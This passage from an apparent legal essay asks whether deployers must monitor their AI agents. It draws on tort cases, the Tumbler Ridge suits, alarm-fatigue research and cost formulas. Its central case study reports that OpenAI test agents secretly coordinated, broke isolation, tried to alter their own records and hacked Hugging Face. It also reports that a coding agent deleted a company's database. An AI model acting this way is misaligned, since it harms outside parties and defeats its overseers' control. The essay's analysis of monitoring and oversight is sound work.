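Security cameras resemble an agent's log more closely, because an owner can install one and never look at the picture. *Benitez v Whitehall Apts. Co., LLC* (2008), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, concerned a 13-year-old girl who said a man had sexually assaulted her in the lift of her apartment building. Three years earlier, the owners had put a camera in the lift to find out who was vandalising its new control panel. The building's cameras fed a monitor and a recorder.

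The judge held that the owners had no duty to install or monitor cameras merely because of earlier crimes. The girl's lawyers pointed to a burglary in the building in 1996, an assault there in 1999 and a robbery a few streets away in 2002. These were too different from the attack, or too distant in time or place, to make it foreseeable.

But the owners might have taken on a duty voluntarily. The girl's mother testified that the building's superintendent had told her someone was always watching the monitor. The girl said that if she had known the camera was not working, she would have asked her mother to come home with her. If this was true, a false sense of security might have left her worse off than if there had been no cameras, so the judge let that claim continue. The New York Appellate Division agreed in *Ruth B. v Whitehall Apt. Co., LLC* (2008), but only because the owners had offered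 no evidence against the claim, and it did not decide whether they had a duty to watch.

A New York Supreme Court judge had taken a similar approach in *Zelster v Goldmore Realty Co* (2005). A man followed a tenant into her building and raped her. The owners said their only camera in the common areas made recordings, and they denied ever telling anyone that somebody was monitoring it. The tenant said they had promised constant monitoring, and the judge let her try to prove it. In both cases, the possible duty depended on what the owners had led tenants to believe, not on what the cameras could show.

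A victim who never knew about a precaution cannot have relied on it. *Mackey v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2020), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned thieves who watch for people withdrawing cash and then rob them elsewhere. The bank had posters, visible only to employees, instructing tellers to warn customers about such thieves. No teller warned Clarence Mackey, and fourteen miles from the bank several men robbed him of the $7,000 he had just withdrawn and about $3,000 more. The judge ruled for the bank because the missing warning had left Mackey no worse off than if the bank had never had the policy, and because he could not have relied on posters he had never seen. The judge added that imposing a duty in such a case might discourage businesses from taking extra precautions.

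California's courts reached a similar result in a case about a shopping centre whose owner had hired guards, partly to stop horseplay. According to a summary by the law firm Severson, a drunk visitor fell from a parking garage wall and argued that the guards should have stopped her. She lost because hiring the guards had neither made her fall more likely nor led her to rely on them.

The purchasing firm's log is like the bank's posters. The visitor with the burned hand had never heard of it, so the firm promised the visitor nothing by switching it on. The firm would be in a weaker position if it had told a chemical supplier that its staff checked the agent's orders around the clock, and the supplier had therefore stopped questioning unusual requests for dangerous products.

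Even constant watching may not reveal a danger. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Melissa Alvardo v. The Blair House* (2014), a camera showed a parking area live on a monitor in a building where a security company employee was always on duty. Two strangers there borrowed a visitor's phone and asked her for a lift to a bus station. She agreed, and after they left the property, the strangers choked her, tied her up and stole her car. The visitor's expert said that a guard should have been watching the monitor and questioned the pair. The court did not decide whether anyone had to watch, because anyone who did would have seen three adults having an ordinary conversation. Entries in an agent's log can look just as harmless. For example, an order for a corrosive fluid would alarm only a reader who knows that the firm normally buys a mild one.

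### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

Lawsuits against OpenAI are testing what a company must do after its system has flagged a danger. According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself.

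The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They say its investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September complaints add that the department responsible for public relations overruled them.

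OpenAI disputes this account of its decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, says the head of global affairs took no part and public relations did not influence the outcome. The company says it reports users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others, and that the conversations did not meet its threshold in 2025. It also says Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which it did not know about until after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

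In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) argues that courts could adapt a duty they already impose on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and another 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat.

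Lior thinks the duty might fit AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because a therapist has to break a promise of confidentiality to warn someone, whereas users of a general-purpose chatbot have weaker claims to confidentiality. But Lior also warns that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms. Unlike Tarasoff's killer, who had named his victim, a chatbot user may talk about violence without naming anyone. A broad duty could also encourage companies to surveil their users, or to stop monitoring them so that they would know nothing. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness but still proposes a narrow duty, starting with conversations that automated systems have flagged.

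The same essay describes a second suit, in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

These cases rest mainly on notice. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations, and its staff had reviewed them, so a court could hold it liable without deciding that it had a duty to scan. Van Rootselaar's second account raises the question of whether a company that has closed a dangerous user's account must check whether the user has opened another, which is closer to the question in *Doe*. The aiding-and-abetting claim looks harder to win because, as Justice Sotomayor explained in *Cox*, such liability requires intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. She noted that the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected such a claim in 2023 against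 social media companies that had not removed enough ISIS posts.

The Tumbler Ridge suits and the rules on copyright and online platforms concern companies watching their users, while the New Jersey cases concern employers watching their staff. In all of them, the people being watched have privacy interests and make their own choices. None of them concerns a company watching an AI agent it has deployed to do its own work.

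### Which ground fits a deployer

An AI agent has no claim to privacy or free speech. A firm that reads its purchasing agent's log is examining its own purchasing, much as it might check its accounts. Lawmakers' main reasons for rejecting general monitoring are therefore much weaker here, but that is not itself a reason to impose a duty to monitor.

Creating the risk gives the deployer a duty to monitor the agent, even if the deployer has received no warning and made no promise. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry garden has to watch it, but a neighbour who can see it equally well does not. The purchasing firm is like the person who lit the fire because it set its agent to work. Its ability to read the log matters only because it affects which precautions are reasonable.

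A deployer's best answer is that creating a risk obliges it to take care, but not necessarily to watch. Someone who burns garden waste in a closed steel incinerator may reasonably go indoors. A block on orders for hazardous products would have stopped the order for the corrosive fluid without anyone reading a log. Under the Hand formula, the purchasing firm would then have to read the log only if doing so prevented enough of the remaining harm to justify the burden. The deployer can add that reading the log may still invade the privacy of its staff and suppliers.

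This answer defeats the claim that every deployer must read its logs. The privacy point is weaker, since a firm can tell its staff that it keeps a log, limit who sees it and have software do most of the reading. But limits on an agent's permissions work only against harms someone thought of in advance. A firm can list the products its purchasing agent may not buy, but listing everything an agent should not do is much harder if that agent can write and run its own code, use the company's passwords and contact anyone on the internet. The more freedom a deployer gives its agent, the less it can rely on limits in place of monitoring, so it can reduce the monitoring that reasonable care requires by granting fewer permissions.

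## Whether deployers can see and stop what their agents do

Premise 3 holds that deployers can observe their AI agents and stop them. Preventing harm this way takes four steps:

1. Software records the action.
2. A person or a program examines the record.
3. Whoever examines it recognises the danger.
4. Someone stops the action before it does harm.

If any one step fails, the others do not prevent the harm. The purchasing firm could log the order for the corrosive fluid and have a clerk read the entry within the hour, but the visitor would still burn a hand if the clerk did not recognise the product's name. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented test of these steps, because both Hugging Face and the company that ran the agents have published accounts of it.

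### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models, including one it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many of them exchanged messages, got onto the internet and looked for answers there. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, because it had built these agents and was using them for its own purposes.

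Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) puts the number of actions at 17,600 and reports that most of them failed. Even if they all happened within two and a half days, they would average about one every twelve seconds, which is slower than the purchasing agent's pace. OpenAI had far more to read. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, that roughly 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also gives a figure of about 1,200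 agents, for 7 to 13 July.

The table below sets what the agents did beside what people noticed. It draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents on an internal system | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet use |
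| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | After a security alert, staff traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system and overloaded it | After a second alert, staff took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | OpenAI reports no response |
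| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no response |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion earlier that week, announced it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | After a third alert, staff began stopping the test |
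| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its role |

Hugging Face therefore did not learn who had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. It had detected the attack without the deployer's help.

### Which steps failed

OpenAI had records detailed enough for its report to date individual actions to the minute, some from as early as April. Some models had tried to alter their own records during testing, but none of the attempts OpenAI found affected the logs its monitors read.

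The second step failed for the most informative of those records, the chains of thought, which are the text a model produces as it reasons about what to do next. OpenAI already had software that checked chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it had used it mainly on agents writing code for its staff, and much less on research tests like this one. The alerts in June and July came from ordinary security and system monitoring, which reacts to things such as odd network traffic or a crash. The chains of thought were much more explicit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one in which an agent observed that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

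Staff still saw several signs of trouble before the break-in, but the third step failed. One team noticed forbidden internet use in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On 27 June responders found that the agents were using an internal system as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that system. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other employees had already come across it twice. It concedes that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

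The logs also contained a more specific warning. On 13 May and again on 26 May, agents in other training runs had used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. But someone reading the logs in May could have learned that OpenAI's agents were using other people's accounts on Hugging Face.

The team's observations in May could matter legally even though they never reached the right people. Allen argued that a shipping company knows what its designated person actually knows, once that person has had a reasonable time to pass it on. If a court applied the same reasoning to the OpenAI team, six weeks would probably be long enough to give the company actual knowledge of its agents' forbidden internet use.

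OpenAI had time to act before the break-in: two weeks after the June alert and six days after the one on 5 July. It had much less time on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools, and took control of research computers. A complete shutdown took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

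All three alerts came on a weekend, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand required a bargee to be aboard only during daylight working hours, when the harbour was busy. AI agents keep working when the office is closed, so a rule based on office hours would have covered little of this incident. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

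### What better monitoring would have done

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks OpenAI missed something basic. He said he did not know why leading AI companies were not analysing their agents' logs, and that doing so sounded to him like "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI has largely accepted the criticism. It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every model that is connected to tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is direct evidence that a deployer could have completed the second step in time, but it comes from the company under criticism, which had also used what it learned from the incident to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour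 in retrospective reviews. It also doesn't show whether staff would have acted on the alert. In June, they had two weeks' warning and did not stop the test.

OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring software. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert. Under these rules, the responders would probably have stopped the June test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

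Monitoring would also have been easier if OpenAI had concentrated on the most dangerous tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they had to work on a task. *Carroll Towing* required a watch where and when accidents were likely. The equivalent here would have been to watch agents stuck for a long time on a task that might be impossible. OpenAI worked out the pattern afterwards, but it could have known beforehand which tasks its models had never solved.

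OpenAI's experiments also support precautions other than monitoring. OpenAI reran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it supplies with Codex, its coding product. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. Under the Hand formula, a court would have to consider that cheaper precaution first and count only the remaining harm when assessing the benefit of monitoring.

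### The lawsuits over the intrusion

TechSpot reports that Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, did so on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

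What OpenAI knew matters because LASST is suing under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. LASST also relies on the state's law against using an AI's autonomy as a defence, which should stop OpenAI from blaming the agents but does not by itself prove that the company knew anything. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own network, so they help to show that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving, but not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face. If the court requires knowledge of the access to Hugging Face, an unread log would be poor evidence of it.

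California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. "Ignored" roughly corresponds to actual knowledge, and "missed" to constructive knowledge. The table above gives some support to both, since staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue, while nobody acted on the chains of thought that described the attack.

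The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state seeks an injunction, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The unfair-competition claim is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. As in the New York case about the lift camera, the company's liability would come from what it told people about its monitoring.

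The state alleges in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report instead describes a joint discovery. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that an OpenAI address had appeared in its own investigation. Either way, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had published news of it.

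The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The warnings came too late to keep the agents out, but they let the organisations replace their passwords and look for damage, which is a good reason to read logs even after an incident.

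OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can take too little care, so this would be a weak defence in a negligence case. But the main claims in both suits do not depend on negligence, so the courts may decide them without ruling on whether deployers in general must monitor their agents. Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved.

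### A deletion that took nine seconds

OpenAI had weeks to act, but PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had almost no time. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's main database and the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was working on a routine task and that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The hosting company later recovered the data.

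Crane could find out afterwards what the agent had done, so the first two steps were possible. But a person watching the log in real time would have had only nine seconds to notice the command, understand that it would destroy the live database and find a way to cancel it. A duty to read the log would have achieved nothing here, even if someone at PocketOS had performed it perfectly. The useful precautions were those that don't depend on anyone reading the log, such as denying the agent permission to delete the database or keeping backups somewhere it could not reach.

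The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed thousands of actions, most of which failed, and each one gave someone reading the logs another chance to notice, whereas at PocketOS a single action did all the damage. The purchasing firm's agent can cause both kinds of harm. If it gradually shifts its orders to an overpriced supplier, a weekly review will limit the loss. If it pays a fraudulent invoice by instant transfer, the money may be gone before any alert arrives. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for the overpriced supplier than for the invoice.

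### How well people watch

A deployer can gain time by holding an action until a person approves it, as the purchasing firm does with orders above $250. This protects people only if the approver pays attention. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. They were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has approved almost every request for months is poorly prepared to notice one that would delete a database.

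Many users stop approving actions one by one. Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but it removes the pause before each action, the only point when a person could have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

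People whose whole job is to watch also lose concentration. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004) reviewed a decade of accidents. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and two thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. The study covered only accidents, so its figures don't measure how often watchkeepers fail overall. But an office worker checking an agent's log has much less reason to stay alert than these officers, who were trained, legally required to keep watch, and risking their own lives.

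### Kolt's argument and software monitors

Kolt argues that monitoring was an imperfect way to control human agents and will be a worse way to control AI agents. Even with people, a principal can rarely watch everything an agent does, and often hires the agent for skills the principal lacks. A company may not know enough engineering to tell whether an outside engineer followed safety standards. Sometimes there is nothing useful to observe. For example, there may be no standard for judging an investment adviser's decision.

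Kolt thinks AI agents make each of these problems harder. They can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, which makes watching them expensive. Deployers may give them work that is difficult to evaluate, such as running an online shop. Agents may also make decisions that people cannot interpret, or take actions that nobody expected. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is circular to rely on people to check systems meant to outperform people. A deployer that assigned someone to check every action would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

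The Hugging Face incident supports the point about scale, since no team of people could have read the output of tens of thousands of agents as they worked. Speed was less of a problem because OpenAI had weeks of warning. The agents' decisions were also not hard to interpret, because many of the agents had written out what they were doing. Agents in other settings may disclose less of their reasoning, and a deployer that buys its agent from a vendor may not be able to see the agent's reasoning at all.

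The obvious reply to Kolt is that software can do the reading. Hugging Face was already using language models to separate real threats from noise in its security telemetry, and they helped flag the attack by connecting several signals. The company then used other AI agents to analyse the complete record of the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. It did all this from records of what the intruders had done to its systems, without seeing the intruders' reasoning. Connecting the signals mattered because so many of the actions had failed. Someone who saw only one agent's log might have found a few unsuccessful commands and no reason to worry.

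Software can also review an action before it happens. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model checks any command that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Such a reviewer examines the record and stops a dangerous action within seconds, so it could work even in a case like PocketOS. This partly answers Kolt's objection that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. The objection does hold when someone reads the log only afterwards.

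But such reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic tested a similar one for Claude Code and reported that it missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. At that rate, a purchasing agent taking 20,000 actions a day would trigger 80 false alarms. A firm might avoid most of them by reviewing only orders and payments, but somebody would have to handle the remaining alarms, and the cost of that work affects whether the monitoring is reasonable.

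Kolt also worries that AI agents used as monitors are open to the same failures as the agents they watch, and that people who come to trust the monitors may give the working agents more freedom, so that a missed warning does more damage. When Hugging Face staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff finished the job with a model they could run on their own computers. A small firm that depended on a commercial model to read its logs might be unable to use it in the kind of emergency the firm had bought it for.

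Software monitors therefore make premise 3 true more often than Kolt's argument suggests, but not in general. They handle the second step well. At the third step they catch many dangerous actions but miss some, and a person often still has to decide whether an alert is serious. OpenAI's staff, who had built the agents, misjudged one such alert in June.

### When the vendor holds the logs

OpenAI could examine everything its agents did and thought because it had built them and ran them on its own computers, but most deployers don't have that access. The purchasing firm rents its agent from a vendor and sees only what the vendor chooses to export. With the default settings described earlier, the export may not even include the products ordered. The firm can ask for more detail, but if the vendor is Anthropic, it can't get the model's extended thinking. OpenAI's improved monitoring relies heavily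 on that kind of text, so a small deployer could not copy OpenAI's approach.

The aftermath of the July attack shows how hard it can be to get records from the company that holds them. TechSpot reports that Delangue has called on OpenAI to release complete traces of what its models did, including which systems they accessed, so that researchers don't have to rely on the company's own summary. California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI and complains that it responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A small customer without subpoena power is unlikely to get more.

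A small deployer can still learn a good deal without the vendor's records. Hugging Face detected the attack from its own telemetry before it knew which model was behind it. The purchasing firm likewise has its bank statements, its suppliers' order confirmations and the deliveries it receives. A clerk who compared each confirmation with a list of usual products could catch the corrosive fluid without seeing the agent's log. But the firm would need the vendor's records to learn why the agent had chosen a product, or that it had found the same item more cheaply elsewhere.

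If a deployer's duty covered only what it could actually see, a firm could reduce its duty by buying an agent with poor logs. The trucking rules had this weakness when the agency excused a carrier from keeping toll receipts that it had never collected. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether a reasonable firm would have chosen that agent for that job. An agent with a bare activity log may be good enough for ordering toner, but choosing it to order dangerous chemicals would be harder to defend, especially if a competing product let the customer see each item and hold the order before it went out.

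## What required monitoring costs

Under Premise 4, people must prevent harm only where the cost is reasonable. A court applying the Hand formula would weigh that cost against the harm that monitoring averts. The purchasing firm's agent, with its 20,000 logged actions a day, serves as the example here, and all the numbers are illustrative.

### The price of catching one harmful action

Clerks who spend 10 seconds on each entry would need about 56 hours to read a day's log of 20,000 entries, so the firm would need seven clerks working eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $2,780 a day. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agent takes a harmful action about every five days. Even if the clerks noticed all of them, the firm would pay about $13,900 for each one it caught.

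Now suppose that software screens the log first and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions. That produces about 200 alerts a day. A clerk who spends three minutes on each needs 10 hours, which costs $500. If the software detects 80 per cent of the harmful actions, it catches 0.16 a day, or about one every six days. Each catch therefore costs $3,125 on average, and the review pays for itself only if the average catch prevents more than that amount of harm.

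The same calculation as a formula is

break-even loss = (f × c) ÷ (h × d × s)

Here f is the false-alarm rate (0.01), c is the cost of checking one alert ($2.50), h is the share of actions that are harmful (0.00001), d is the share of harmful actions that the software detects (0.8), and s is the share of detected harmful actions that someone stops in time (so far, 1).

The number of actions does not appear in the formula, because a busier agent sets off more false alarms and takes more harmful actions for the software to catch, in the same proportion. A deployer therefore can't show that monitoring is unreasonable just by pointing to the size of its log, though the other numbers in the formula matter a great deal.

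| Change to the example | Review cost per day | Harmful actions stopped per day | Loss each catch must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 0.16 | $3,125 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | $50 | 0.16 | $313 |
| False alarms rise to 5% | $2,500 | 0.16 | $15,625 |
| Half the catches come too late | $500 | 0.08 | $6,250 |
| Nine in ten catches come too late | $500 | 0.016 | $31,250 |
| The software checks only the day's 500 orders and payments | $12.50 | 0.16 | $78 |

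With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the review costs nearly as much as reading everything. The last row assumes that all harmful actions are orders or payments. If only half were, the break-even loss would double to $156, which is still very low. A firm that knows which of its agent's actions can do damage can therefore monitor it cheaply.

Whether monitoring is worth any of these prices depends on how much a harmful action costs. If the average is $500, perhaps because the agent ordered something twice, the review in the first row costs $500 a day and saves $80. If the average is $50,000, it saves $8,000 a day. A firm's own experience can mislead it about the average. Suppose 99 harmful orders in 100 cost $200 each and the other costs $500,000. The average is about $5,200, so the review saves more than it costs, but the firm could go more than a year without catching an order worth more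 than $200, and a manager might reasonably but wrongly cancel the review on the basis of that record.

The firm will also tend to count only the harm it expects to pay for, whereas the Hand formula includes all of the injury to the visitor who burned a hand on the cleaning fluid.

The $500 covers only the clerk. If the software cost one cent per action to run, it would add $200 a day and raise the break-even loss to $4,375. Reading logs closely can take a lot of computing. Losey writes in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion involved more than seven billion logs and millions of hours of work by AI chips. But that investigation reconstructed an extraordinary event, and routine monitoring would need much less computing.

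### Alarm fatigue

These sums depend on the clerk checking the two-hundredth alert of the day as carefully as the first, even though there are 1,250 false alarms for every real one. Hospital staff face a similar problem, because most alarms from bedside monitors need no response. The monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. The tendency to react more slowly to these alarms, or to ignore them, is called alarm fatigue.

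*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurse scientists examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. Of 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

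Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to find out whether needless alarms slow nurses down (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*). They measured how long a nurse took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the estimated time was 2.8 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, the times were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illnesses, so these could explain the slower responses instead of alarm fatigue.

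Other evidence suggests that staff tire of alarms but still respond faster to serious ones. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a later study by Bonafide and colleagues, in which the response time was 1.2 minutes for alarms signalling a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest. Responses also slowed by 15 per cent with each hour of a nurse's shift. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff acknowledged the most serious alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed the response to a serious alarm by one second, while about five extra alarms an hour caused the same delay for a minor one. The researchers could not determine which alarms were true.

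People therefore seem to cope better with many alarms if each one shows how serious it is. On the ward where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, most alarms also sent the nurse a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor". An alert that told the purchasing firm's clerk only that an order was "unusual" would be about as unhelpful. The clerk might judge an alert in seconds if it showed the corrosive fluid beside the mild product the firm normally buys.

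Hospitals have also cut the number of alarms. WAMC's *Silencing Many Hospital Alarms Leads to Better Health Care* (2014) reports that one unit at Boston Medical Center went from 90,000 alarms a week to 10,000. The hospital silenced many low-level warnings, upgraded a few others to crisis alarms, and let nurses adjust the settings for individual patients.

Reviewing patients one at a time has done less to reduce alarms across a whole ward. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports a randomised trial in which staff on four of eight hospital units met to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms for those patients fell by 97 a day more than alarms for other patients, but the units' overall rates did not measurably improve because staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day. The researchers advise hospitals to start with default settings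 and short delays before an alarm sounds.

But monitors set to sound fewer alarms can miss real problems. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) describe a trial that set the alarm for low blood oxygen at 85 per cent instead of the usual 90. Alarms fell by 61 per cent, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuine oxygen shortage. Paine and colleagues called such ways of reducing alarms "promising but still unproven". In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) still found the long-term benefits uncertain.

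If tired clerks at the purchasing firm dismissed half the real alerts, the break-even loss would double to $6,250. The firm could reduce the fatigue by raising the threshold for an alert, but eventually it would miss something the old setting would have caught, and the injured person's lawyer would blame the change. If courts treated every raised threshold as carelessness, firms would keep noisy systems that their staff had learned to ignore. Courts would do better to ask whether the threshold was sensible given what the firm knew when it chose it.

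### The people in the logs

An agent's log also records what the people who work with it do. A year of entries like those for the toner order would show roughly when the office manager starts work, how quickly they approve orders, and whether they ever refuse one. If the firm records full content, the log also holds what the manager typed and what suppliers wrote back. A customer-service agent's log could contain customers' home addresses, complaints about money and health details.

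The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. A monitoring duty encourages firms to collect and keep more, because the log entry that explains an accident is often one that nobody expected to need. How long a firm needs an entry also depends on its purpose. The firm needs it for a few days to catch a bad order before it ships, but for much longer to defend itself against the injured visitor, who in many places has two or three years to sue.

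The firm could keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete the text of messages after 30 days, keep the bare list of actions for three years, and preserve everything about an order once someone complains. This would work for the burned hand, which the visitor would probably report at once. But if an agent had steadily overpaid one supplier, the firm might not notice for a year, and by then it would have deleted the prices the agent had turned down.

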